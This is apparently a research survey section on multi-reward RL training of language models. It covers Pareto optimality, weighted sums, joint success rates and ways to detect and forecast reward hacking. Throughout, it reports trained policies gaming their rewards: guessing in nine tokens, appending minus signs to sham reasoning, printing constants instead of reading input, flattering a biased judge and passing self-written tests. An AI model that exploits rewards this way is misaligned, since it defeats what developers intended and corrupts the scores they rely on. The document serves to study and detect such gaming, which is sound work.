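One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome dominates, so on the front no component can improve without another falling. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that several scores can often improve together while a policy is far from the front, and that the unavoidable conflicts appear close to it.

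A policy that moves along the Pareto front gives up some of one reward component to gain more of another, which may be the trade-off the weights specify. A policy below the front could improve on at least one component without losing any of the others. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics runs, one policy trained with changing weights beat the fixed-weight policy on accuracy, format and length, so no preference among those components can justify the fixed-weight policy. This doesn't prove exploitation, because poor training can also leave a policy below the front.

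A policy can be on the Pareto front and still be exploiting the reward. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B from Li and colleagues' brevity experiment. TAG is their gated reward, which gives credit for brevity only when the answer is right.

| Training reward | Correct | Under 200 tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 50.3% | 19.9% | 11.8% |
| Plain sum | 20.7% | 100% | 20.7% |
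| TAG | 43.8% | 70.5% | 33.2% |

None of the three trained policies dominates another on correctness and brevity, so even the one that guesses in nine tokens is Pareto optimal among the three. Li and colleagues therefore don't treat Pareto optimality across the reward components as proof that nothing went wrong. The true Pareto front is also unknown, since the untrained mix of short solutions and quick guesses described earlier would dominate the plain-sum policy.

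### What a weighted sum can select

Suppose a policy can write three types of response, with average scores for correctness and brevity of (0.9, 0.1), (0.45, 0.45) and (0.1, 0.9). None dominates another. If correctness has a weight of w and brevity a weight of 1 − w, their totals are

- 0.1 + 0.8w for the first
- 0.45 for the balanced response
- 0.9 − 0.8w for the last

For every w, at least one extreme response earns 0.5 or more, so the balanced one is never the best choice. At w = 0.5 the extremes tie, and a tiny change in w makes one or the other the best choice. A small change in the weights can therefore cause a large fall in one component, even if both scores are sound.

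A policy can also randomize. If it writes each extreme response half the time, its average scores are (0.5, 0.5), which dominate the balanced response. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that the average scores of all randomized policies form a convex shape, without dents, so weighted sums can reach every point on the Pareto front. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a similar result to defend weighted sums. But the weights that make a point optimal may not single it out. In the example, the even mixture is optimal only at w = 0.5, where every other mixture of the two extremes is equally good.

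*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that fixed weights miss parts of the Pareto front when training language models, because scores depend on the model's parameters in a non-convex way. This conflicts with the convexity proof partly because the proof covers every randomized policy, while training explores only those that a particular network and algorithm can reach.

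*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports that agents trained on weighted sums in discrete environments struggled to find solutions in the dents of the front and lost some they had found earlier. Chebyshev scalarization, which scores an option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal, found more of these solutions but not all. In the example, with an ideal of (1, 1) and equal weights, this rule selects the balanced response because its largest shortfall is 0.55, compared with 0.9 for each of the other two.

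Randomizing changes what individual users get, even when it improves the averages. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compare a car that always stops halfway to the destination with one that completes half of its trips and never starts the rest. Both make the same average progress, but Knox and colleagues would rather use the second, a preference that a reward proportional to progress can't express.

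### Joint success

Average scores also don't show how often a single response meets both goals. If 50% of responses are correct and 50% are short, the share that are both can be anything from 0% to 50%. In general, for shares p and q, the joint share lies between max(0, p + q − 1) and the smaller of p and q. Finding the actual share requires counting the responses that meet both goals.

In the brevity experiment, training on the plain sum instead of correctness alone raised the share of answers that were both short and correct (the joint rate) but sharply lowered pass@4. Judged by the joint rate alone, this collapse would look like progress. On Qwen3-4B, the joint rate rose from 0.118 to 0.207 while pass@4 fell from 0.634 to 0.220. On Qwen3-1.7B, the joint rate rose from 0.043 to 0.119, again with a large fall in pass@4.

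The gain came from guessing. All of the larger model's answers were short, including the correct ones. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the chance of at least one correct answer only from 20.7% to 22.0%, so the model was probably repeating much the same guess. After training on correctness alone, the extra attempts raised that chance from 50.3% to 63.4%.

For programming, Li and colleagues measured the share of programs that were correct and ran faster than a human reference solution. Adding the 60-millisecond component lowered this share from 10.3% to 4.3% on the smaller model but raised it from 16.4% to 20.1% on the larger one, although pass@4 fell on both.

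Ba and colleagues use joint rates to evaluate image generators. Their joint domination rate is the share of images that beat a baseline model's images on every score, and their joint collapse rate is the share that do worse on every score. With their method, 48.0% of images improved on both of two scores, but only 17.1% improved on all four scores they used. A shortcut could easily produce an image that gains on one score and loses on the other three. Neither rate counts such an image, so the mixed cases need a separate count.

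### How the verdict depends on the true reward

A designer who has no use for answers longer than 200 tokens would prefer the plain-sum policy to the one trained on correctness alone. A designer who sees brevity as a minor convenience would not. Li and colleagues state the condition exactly for the three-action model described earlier, in which the plain sum leads the policy to guess. Let w_P and w_A be the values that the designer truly places on correctness and brevity, with w_P greater than w_A. A policy that always works the problem out is then worth more than one that always guesses by

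(1 − η)(ρw_P − w_A)

where η is again the chance of earning both points and ρ the success rate of a worked solution otherwise. If η and ρ are below 1, the plain sum hacks the true reward exactly when ρw_P > w_A. If only correctness matters, any success rate above zero is enough. If only short correct answers matter, both actions are worth η and there is nothing to choose between them.

The same comparison works for the trained policies in the table. Let a correct answer be worth 1 and a short one v:

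- below v ≈ 0.13, the correctness-only policy is best
- between 0.13 and 0.78, the TAG policy is best
- above 0.78, the plain-sum policy is best

The guesses are an acceptable trade-off only if the designer values brevity almost as much as correctness. We don't have to weigh two values this way in the negative-answer experiment, because a minus sign has no value in itself.

The training weights are only weak evidence of v. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, to be interpreted in the setting it was written for. A designer who gave brevity a full point while looking at 300-token solutions may never have considered nine-token guesses.

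### Checking the reward before training

Earlier work on reward design offers some checks that need no training run. Knox and colleagues separate outcomes that the designer values from hints about how to achieve them. For a car, low fuel cost is a valued outcome and staying in the centre of the lane is a hint. If the weights are right, optimizing valued outcomes may sacrifice one for another but won't reduce their total value, whereas optimizing a hint can reduce it. At least 13 of the 19 autonomous driving papers they reviewed included hints in the reward.

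Misweighting, the error that Pan and colleagues describe, violates the condition that the weights are right. Checking whether the training reward and the true reward rise together won't reliably reveal this or other errors. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rewards over 30 runs of each policy they examined, and found reward hacking even where the correlation was strongly positive.

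A better check is to compare specific cases. Knox and colleagues tested whether each reward function scored a car that stays parked above one that crashes halfway through its trip. Seven of the nine they could test scored the crash higher. They then calculated the crash risk above which each function would score staying parked higher than driving. In every case, that risk was at least as high as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

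The same calculation applies to language models rewarded for correctness and brevity with fixed weights. A long attempt earns more on average than a short wrong guess only if its chance of success exceeds the brevity weight divided by the correctness weight. That threshold is 100% with equal weights, so the long attempt never earns more, and it falls to 11% when correctness is weighted 0.9 and brevity 0.1. A designer can decide whether the threshold is acceptable before training the model.

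*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turned such comparisons into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) also used it to tune and learn rewards. The score measures how well a reward's ranking of pairs of behaviours matches a person's:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. A perfect match gives a score of 1.

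Suppose a person ranks four kinds of response from best to worst: right and short, right and long, wrong and short, wrong and long. The plain sum ties the middle two and TAG ties the last two, so each scores 0.91. Weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity score 1, but they led to collapse in the brevity experiment and TAG didn't. A ranking of finished responses leaves out how likely the policy is to produce each one. The 2025 definition also allows comparisons between probability distributions, so a person could rank an uncertain attempt against a sure guess. The result still depends on people stating their preferences reliably.

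### Measuring the goal from outside

The most direct way to test a trained policy for exploitation is to measure the goal with something other than the training reward. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) checked whether robots completed 20 manipulation tasks when trained on rewards written by automated systems. It found that 10.4% of the rewards from one system, Eureka, and 4.7% from another, URDP, let robots score highly while failing the task.

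An outside measure can fail to reveal a collapse if the task is so hard that guessing scores almost as well as trying to solve it. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on hard mathematics problems, of which it initially solved about 6%. Training on correctness alone raised accuracy to 20.1%. Training on the plain sum of correctness and brevity rewards produced a median response of only eight tokens, but accuracy still reached 17.2%, so the collapse looked like a modest trade-off. On easier problems, the same kind of collapse left accuracy below 30%, compared with 76.6% for correctness alone.

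The limit on response length can also distort the measure. Before training, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 5.0% of the hard problems with a limit of 512 tokens and 67.8% with a limit of 8,192. Under a tight limit, a policy that merely writes less can appear to reason better because the limit cuts off fewer of its answers, so a fair test needs a limit that leaves room for a full solution.

### Reading responses by reward profile

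Reading a policy's responses shows how it earned its reward. If the rewards are for correctness and brevity, one can sort responses into four groups by whether they are correct and whether they are brief, then read a random sample from each. In Li and colleagues' examples, the brevity policy fills an answer template with a guessed number, the negative-answer policy adds a negative constant to a sentence of sham reasoning, and the programming policy prints a constant without reading the input. TAG's fast program replaces a slow nested loop with a single pass through the data. Li and colleagues chose examples in which the plain sum failed and TAG succeeded, so the examples show what the shortcuts look like but not how common they are.

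Identifying exploitation requires reading the responses, not just counting how many fit each profile. On Qwen3-4B, 37.3% of TAG's responses were short and wrong, compared with 8.1% after training on correctness alone. TAG gives no reward for such responses, so many may be failed attempts at a short solution. Under the plain sum, short, wrong responses are mostly bare guesses.

Knox and colleagues suggest a more rigorous version of this test, which removes the suspicious behaviour from a response with as few changes as possible and scores both versions. If the worse version earns more, the reward encourages the fault. But the edited response may require an ability that the policy lacks. Changing a wrong answer of −7 to the correct 7 raises the reward under weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so this reward passes the test. Qwen3-1.7B still learned to give negative answers under it, because it could produce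 a minus sign much more easily than a solution.

### Retraining with a component removed or reweighted

Retraining from the same starting model can show what caused a drop in performance. Qwen3-4B was more than twice as accurate without the brevity component, so adding that component caused most of the shortfall. But an ordinary trade-off would also produce a shortfall. The experiment measures how much accuracy was lost to brevity, and the designer has to decide whether the brevity was worth that loss.

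Changing a weight gives more information, because a policy with many intermediate options should shift its behaviour gradually as the weight changes. Li and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they varied λ, the value of brevity in TAG, from 0.25 to 4 on Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, while the share of short responses ranged from 43.2% to 62.0%. When they varied the weight on negative answers in a plain sum, every run ended at the same extreme. This contrast makes exploitation a more likely explanation but doesn't prove it, since a weighted sum of two sound components can also jump between extremes.

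A new run that dominates the old one would be the strongest result, because it would rule out an unavoidable trade-off. But a single retraining can mislead, so each version needs several runs. For example, two rewards that give identical advantages led to similar accuracies (11.9% and 12.5%) in the brevity setting on Qwen3-1.7B, but to very different policies on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Training on each component alone

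Training on one reward component at a time shows what that component encourages. Ba and colleagues trained an image generator only on CLIP, a score for how well an image matches its description. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while two scores for human preference had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. They see this as a conflict between goals. It could also reflect a flaw in CLIP, which predicted people's choices between images only 60.3% of the time, compared with 88.5% for the best of the scores. The run alone doesn't show which score is responsible for the divergence.

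To choose the anchor for TAG, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model, called a probe, on each component alone for 300 steps. The anchor is the component whose probe drifts least from the original model. To measure drift, they divide the probability the probe gave each token it generated by the probability the original model would have given it, take the logarithm, and average over all tokens. The table gives the drift of the auxiliary probe, then that of the matching correctness probe.

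| Auxiliary component | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 200 tokens | 3.47 and 0.29 | 4.18 and 1.01 |
| Negative answer | 4.25 and 0.18 | 1.46 and 0.52 |
| Under 60 ms | 0.82 and 0.069 | 0.69 and 0.040 |
| Under 3 ms | 1.11 and 0.069 | 0.82 and 0.040 |

The auxiliary probes moved 2.8 to 23 times as far as the correctness probes, so the method chose correctness every time.

Drift needs to be measured on the probe's responses because the original model's responses may almost never contain the shortcut. Suppose the original model uses a shortcut once in a million responses and the probe uses it in 5% of them. This change adds about 0.5 to the drift per response when measured on the probe's responses, but at most about 0.05 when measured on the original model's. When Li and colleagues measured drift on the original model's responses for Qwen3-4B, brevity scored 0.15 and correctness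 0.68, which would have made brevity the anchor.

Low drift doesn't prove that a component is sound, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In their simplified model, a probe that ends up always choosing one action has drifted by −ln(p), where p is that action's original probability. A shortcut that the model already used half the time would give a drift of 0.69, and a genuine skill that it showed 5% of the time would give 3.0, so the method would treat the shortcut as sound. This error didn't occur with the 3-millisecond component, even though 64% of the smaller model's programs already exited that fast.

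Dividing by length may also favour correctness in the brevity comparison. If the brevity probe on Qwen3-1.7B produces nine tokens per response and the correctness probe produces 300, their drifts per response are about 31 and 87, which reverses the order. A model may also have to change a lot to learn something useful, so high drift doesn't prove a flaw. Correctness was the sound component in all of these experiments, so they don't show whether the method would reject a faulty correctness check.

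## Do the curves of single components give early warning?

Plotting the component scores separately takes almost no extra work, because the training software already computes them. The curves can show a fall in correctness that the total hides, but there is little evidence that they give warning before it happens. The most careful test of a warning rule is in Wang's dark room study, and only one of that rule's three conditions involves a reward component.

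### What makes a warning useful

A useful warning comes early enough to act on, rarely goes off in healthy runs, and uses thresholds set before the test.

Lead time matters because a developer may be unable to repair a collapsed policy. In Wang's household-task runs, where GRPO amplified a tiny reward for predicting observations, nothing restored an agent's success rate once it had reached zero. Removing the prediction reward earlier helped. When Wang faded it out while success was still rising, the agent finished at 40.1% success, compared with 49.5% for an agent that never had the reward. With a slower fade, the reward still had about two thirds of its original strength when success began to fall, and the agent ended at zero even though the reward had almost vanished by the last 30 steps. Useful lead time therefore runs from the warning to the start of the decline, which in these runs came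 10 to 40 steps before success reached zero.

False alarms matter more when collapses are rare. Suppose that 5 of 100 runs collapse, and that an alarm goes off in all five and in 10% of the healthy runs. About two thirds of the alarms are then false, so a developer who stops training at every alarm will mostly abandon healthy runs.

Researchers have to set the thresholds first because a training log contains dozens of curves and most studies contain few collapses. If 20 irrelevant curves each have an even chance of rising before any given collapse, then on average two or three will rise before all three collapses in a study by luck.

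### What to log

A program can compute five informative quantities from the scores of each batch.

| Quantity | Possible sign of trouble | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of each component | Correctness falls while the total rises | Shows the loss only as it happens |
| Variance within groups | An auxiliary component supplies most of the variance of the total | Doesn't show whether the policy can exploit that component |
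| Covariance with the total | Correctness has a negative covariance | Can miss a change of strategy |
| Tails of the raw measurement | The longest responses grow while the mean score stays full | Depends on few responses |
| Frequency of each reward profile | More wrong answers get full auxiliary marks | Includes honest failed attempts |

In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics run, the mean correctness score showed the fall in accuracy between steps 35 and 40 only as it happened.

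Variance within groups shows which component drives a GRPO update, however small its weight. Wang argues that a component is dangerous if the policy can learn to earn it and it keeps varying while it dominates the groups. This account fits every reward-driven collapse in the study. It also predicted damage from a reward for answering recall questions, but the agent trained with that reward finished at 44.3%, about level with the 44.1% average for ordinary training. Wang logged only batch averages of the prediction reward, so the study didn't directly measure that reward's share of the variance.

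A cruder measure is the share of groups in which every attempt failed. Only auxiliary components can separate the responses in those groups, so the share measures how often they alone determine the update. In two collapsing runs with eight attempts per task, Wang logged a rise from between 0.5 and 0.6 to 1.00, where the share stayed once success had reached zero. In healthy runs it fell to about 0.25. The share follows the success rate closely, so it may add little lead time.

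Under the covariance rule, a component's mean should fall next if its covariance with the total is negative. Suppose correctness, format and length count equally, and a group contains seven wrong answers with full marks for format and length and one right answer that fails both checks. The wrong answers score 2 and the right one scores 1. Correctness has a covariance of −0.11 with the total, and the update makes the right answer less likely.

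This check never gives a warning when the reward has only two equally weighted pass/fail components. A right answer always scores at least one point and a wrong answer at most one, so correctness can't have a negative covariance with the total. But in Li and colleagues' largest model, accuracy under such a reward held up for most of training and then dropped to 4.4%. The check misses this because it treats each response separately, while a policy can switch from one strategy to another and lose the right answers that came with the old one. A better check is to sort responses by strategy, for example by length, and compare the average totals. In the earlier example, bare guesses scored higher on average than worked solutions, even though no wrong answer outscored a right one.

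A pass/fail length score doesn't show how far responses are from the limit, so it helps to track the longest responses too. In the runs that Liu and colleagues trained with a 4,000-token limit, the longest response in each batch grew sharply under GRPO after about step 400, while under GDPO it kept getting shorter. The average length score stayed nearly perfect in both runs and could hardly show this difference, since one overlong response among 512 lowers it only to 0.998. But correctness under GRPO began to decline at about the same time, so the maximum length distinguished the runs without clearly giving early warning. The maximum also depends on a single response, so the 99th percentile or the share of responses over the limit would give a steadier curve.

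Unlike the separate means, profile frequencies show which scores occur together. The most direct sign of a shortcut in these scores is a rise in the share of short, wrong responses, but someone still has to read a sample of those responses to tell guesses from failed attempts.

### Why a full score is a poor alarm

An alarm that goes off when an auxiliary component nears its maximum would be simple to build, but it would not have distinguished between Liu and colleagues' two runs. It would have gone off at about step 100 in both. Correctness began its late decline some 300 steps later under GRPO but kept improving to the end under GDPO.

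Saturation can even make a component harmless, because a score that no longer varies adds nothing to the update. Before the run finished, Wang registered a forecast that saturation would protect an agent rewarded for improving its predictions. But prediction accuracy levelled off at 0.92, so the reward kept varying and harmed the agent, which finished at 32.1%, against an average of 44.1% for ordinary training. A second run also ended below its baseline.

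Entropy, which measures how varied the model's outputs are, is another common candidate for an alarm. It fell before the collapses Wang reported, but it also fell in healthy runs. One agent's entropy dropped to 0.095 while it was winning more games, and another's reached 0.04 just before its success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. After a collapse, entropy rose again to between 0.39 and 0.52, so its current value alone could make a collapsed policy look like one with healthy variety.

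Good scores for valid actions and correct formatting don't rule out collapse either. Wang compared a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent with a healthy one of the same size. The collapsed agent chose invalid actions only 0.5% of the time, compared with 17.3% for the healthy one, and always wrote its predictions in the correct format. But it repeated its previous action 93% of the time and visited an average of 1.25 locations per game, compared with 4.6 for the healthy one.

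### The dark room warning rule

Wang combined three signs into one rule. It raises an alarm once a run has shown all of the following:

- entropy has declined
- prediction accuracy has reached at least 0.95
- the agent uses at least 95% of the steps allowed, which means at least 47.5 of 50

The rule uses the run's history because the signs tend to appear one after another. Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs, one for each of three model sizes and one in which the prediction reward faded slowly. Wang then froze the rule and applied it once to 14 other runs, three collapsed and 11 healthy. A run counted as healthy if success never stayed at zero during training, so the healthy runs include agents that performed poorly.

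The rule caught all three collapses:

| Collapsed run | Steps from alarm to collapse |
|---|---|
| Eight attempts per task | 73 |
| Prediction reward at a tenth of its usual size | 53 |
| Sixteen attempts per task | 13 |

The alarm also went off in one of the 11 healthy runs. The agent in that run earned a reward for reporting confidence and looked normal during training, but it scored 38.6% in the final test, below the baseline average of 44.1%. Wang therefore counts "at most one" false alarm.

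These results are encouraging, but 14 runs are too few to measure the rule's error rates precisely. A rule that catches only half of all collapses would still catch three out of three 12.5% of the time. A rule that gives a false alarm in 30% of healthy runs would give at most one in 11 runs about 11% of the time. The runs were also closely related, since all three collapses involved the same 4-billion-parameter model, game and prediction reward. Wang had already learned from two of the healthy runs that entropy alone gives false alarms, so those two were not independent tests of the combined rule. Excluding them leaves one false alarm in nine healthy runs.

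The reported lead times overstate how early the warnings came. Wang measured them to the first check at which success fell to 6.5% or less and stayed there, not to the start of the decline. With a check every five steps, a 13-step warning leaves two or three checks, and in the runs used to set the thresholds, the decline had often begun before the warning. Wang also reports that the combined pattern came 15 to 30 steps before the decline, but this can hardly be true of the smallest model, whose decline began by step 20. Wang did not test whether acting on an alarm would save a run, since the early fade that prevented a collapse followed a schedule.

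Five more reward-driven collapses finished after the test date, and Wang never scored them against the rule. Two came from WebShop, a simulated online store. In one of these, success never rose above 9.4%, so the run had no healthy period in which a warning could appear.

The rule also misses a kind of failure that Wang found in agents built on an 8-billion-parameter model. These agents learned to predict observations through a separate training loss instead of through the reward, and two of three runs collapsed. In one, success reached 71.9% and then fell to zero at about step 85. In the other, the agent's text at each step shrank from 179 to 36 tokens, but its games didn't run to the maximum length, so the run never met the rule's third condition.

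A different task would need different conditions. Wang's collapsed agents use every available step, whereas Li and colleagues' collapsed mathematics policies answer in nine tokens. The length condition would have to be reversed, and a developer would have to know that before the run.

### Finding the onset after training

Measuring lead time requires knowing when exploitation began. Wang and colleagues built a test environment called CHERRL that shows this, and trained policies in it with deliberately biased judges. One judge scores each response against a rubric. A second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response contains a chosen feature: particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise of itself or a fixed layout. The rubric score alone is the clean measure of quality.

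Qwen3-4B trained with one bias at a time on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. In the other two, warm phrases in instruction following and the fixed layout in medicine, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to discover during training.

Wang and colleagues place the onset at the first step that meets two conditions. The average gap between the total and the clean score has to reach a threshold between 0.08 and 0.12, meaning that 16% to 24% of responses earn the bonus. The feature also has to appear in a minimum share of the highest-scoring responses, set between 15% and 30%. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and chose the step that came up most often.

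| Task and rewarded feature | Onset (range) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, warm closing | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| Medical, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| Instructions, fixed layout | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appears in responses that the clean score judges good and bad during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in good ones. Within each task, the policy found biases with higher odds ratios sooner. This fits the covariance rule, because both the clean score and the bonus reinforce a feature that is more common in good responses. The pattern also held when Wang and colleagues changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0.

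The odds ratio is the closest thing in the study to an early warning, because for some biases it uses data from hundreds of steps before the onset. But the evidence comes from six runs, and the analysis doesn't separate the odds ratio from how common each feature was at the start. A developer would also have to know which feature to measure, and in an ordinary run they usually don't.

How fast exploitation spread after the onset depended on how easily the model could produce the feature. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it succeeded 95% to 100% of the time for words, warm phrases and self-praise, but only 66% of the time for the layout. The layout was the only feature that spread slowly in training. Its share of the top-scoring responses took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. A warning with the same lead time would therefore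 leave much more time to act for the layout than for the other features.

An onset in CHERRL doesn't always lead to a collapse. The medical policy that learned warm closings scored 43.2 on HealthBench, slightly above the original model's 42.8 but below the 47.4 scored by a policy trained without the bias. The one that learned self-praise fell to 36.1.

These experiments can't show whether the gap between the total and the clean score predicts exploitation, because the gap is part of the definition of exploitation's onset. A monitor that used the same threshold would agree with the onset by construction. A fair test would need to define the onset by something else, such as human judgements of the responses.

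Wang and colleagues also built a detector, an AI agent that examines the log of a finished run, including the prompts, responses, total scores and rubrics. It doesn't use component curves. The agent compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, measures how often the shortcut appears and narrows down the step at which its frequency began to rise sharply. The next table shows the total errors over the six runs. For the monitors that missed three runs, the totals cover only the other three.

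| Detector | Steps from the onsets | Steps outside the onset ranges | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| General coding agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor, no scores | 217 | 172 | 3 |
| Fixed monitor, with total scores | 300 | 255 | 3 |

The fixed monitors read a few responses from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judge each step separately. Showing them the total scores didn't help, which suggests that comparing responses across steps matters more than seeing the reward. Of the specialized agent's 120 steps of error, 82 came from the layout bias, where its answer still fell within the wide range of plausible onsets.

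The agent placed two onsets a few steps too early, at 86 instead of 91 and at 454 instead of 460, but it had the complete logs, so these answers aren't early warnings. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test can't measure a false alarm rate. The detector costs about five cents per run, so a developer could afford to use it repeatedly during training, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it that way.

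### Forecasting the onset before training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict the onset before a run begins. They collected 325 training runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters solved programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, but each of the two environments had a loophole. In one, the model could earn the 3 points by passing a test function it wrote itself. In the other, it could earn them just by passing the examples shown in the prompt.

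Component curves do not reveal such loopholes. A correct program and a successful hack both earn the full 3.5 points, so the compile and test scores rise the same way whichever the policy learns. The earlier signatures can reveal a policy that gives up one component for another, but not one that satisfies a faulty component.

Deng and colleagues therefore track behaviour instead of scores. A separate program labels every response as correct, hacking or other, and they define the onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses are hacks. Their simulator starts with the probability of each label on each problem. At every simulated step, it

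1. draws a batch of labels from the current probabilities
2. calculates which labels GRPO would reinforce
3. adjusts the probabilities on all problems, using effects learned from real runs

In the third step, a hack on one problem can make hacks on other problems more likely. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onsets, which matters because real runs with identical settings differ widely.

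For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model, then predicted the larger model's median onset under eight training setups that varied the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses per problem. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average. Using the median of five real runs to predict five others with the same setup gave an error of 23.5%, and 44.5% in the most variable case. The simulator also ranked the setups better, with a correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67.

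One setup had an error of exactly zero under both methods, probably because its runs rarely reached the 50% threshold and were therefore assigned an onset at the last step. Without that setup, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the other method. The simulator's advantage nearly disappears for early onsets, which matter most to a developer who wants to stop training in time. For predictions of the step by which a fifth of runs have reached the onset, the simulator's loss was 7.9% and the other method's was 8.3%.

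In the experiments, the initial rate of hacking was also a poor predictor of the onset. Some policies that hacked more often before training took longer to reach it. Sampling more responses per problem could make the onset earlier, probably because the policy found rare hacks sooner. Putting easy problems first could also make it earlier. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four problem orders, which in real training delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders.

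Such forecasts require a known exploit, a reliable way to label it and earlier runs on the same set of problems. Adding the label to the reward as a penalty makes it less useful as a warning, because the policy can learn to keep using the exploit in ways the detector misses.

### Component curves in reward design

Component curves have a more established use between runs, in deciding how to change the reward. *Eureka* (2023) automates this for reinforcement learning tasks such as robot control. A language model writes several reward functions as code, each of which must list its components separately. The system trains a policy on each function and records the value of every component at several checkpoints, along with a separate measure of task success. The language model then uses these numbers to write an improved reward function.

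The paper calls this *reward reflection* and gives two reasons for it. The task measure alone doesn't show which part of a reward needs changing, and the same reward can work well with one training algorithm or setting and badly with another. For example, a robot might earn one component for reaching a door handle and another for opening the door. If the reaching score is at its maximum and the opening score stays at zero, the designer can tell which part to revise from the separate curves, but not from the mediocre total.

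The feedback still depends on an outside measure of success, and the component values can't correct that measure if it is wrong. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka can refine a reward but can't define good performance on its own.

The numbers also don't show why a component stays low. The robot at the door might be pulling when it should push, or its hand might be slipping off the handle. *RDA* (2026) addresses this with a model that can interpret images. The model examines the robot's behaviour, identifies what went wrong and checks which subtasks the robot completed. *RDA* compares this approach with a version of Eureka that receives only the mean, minimum and maximum of each component. The robot tests described earlier showed that some of Eureka's rewards were exploitable even with component feedback.
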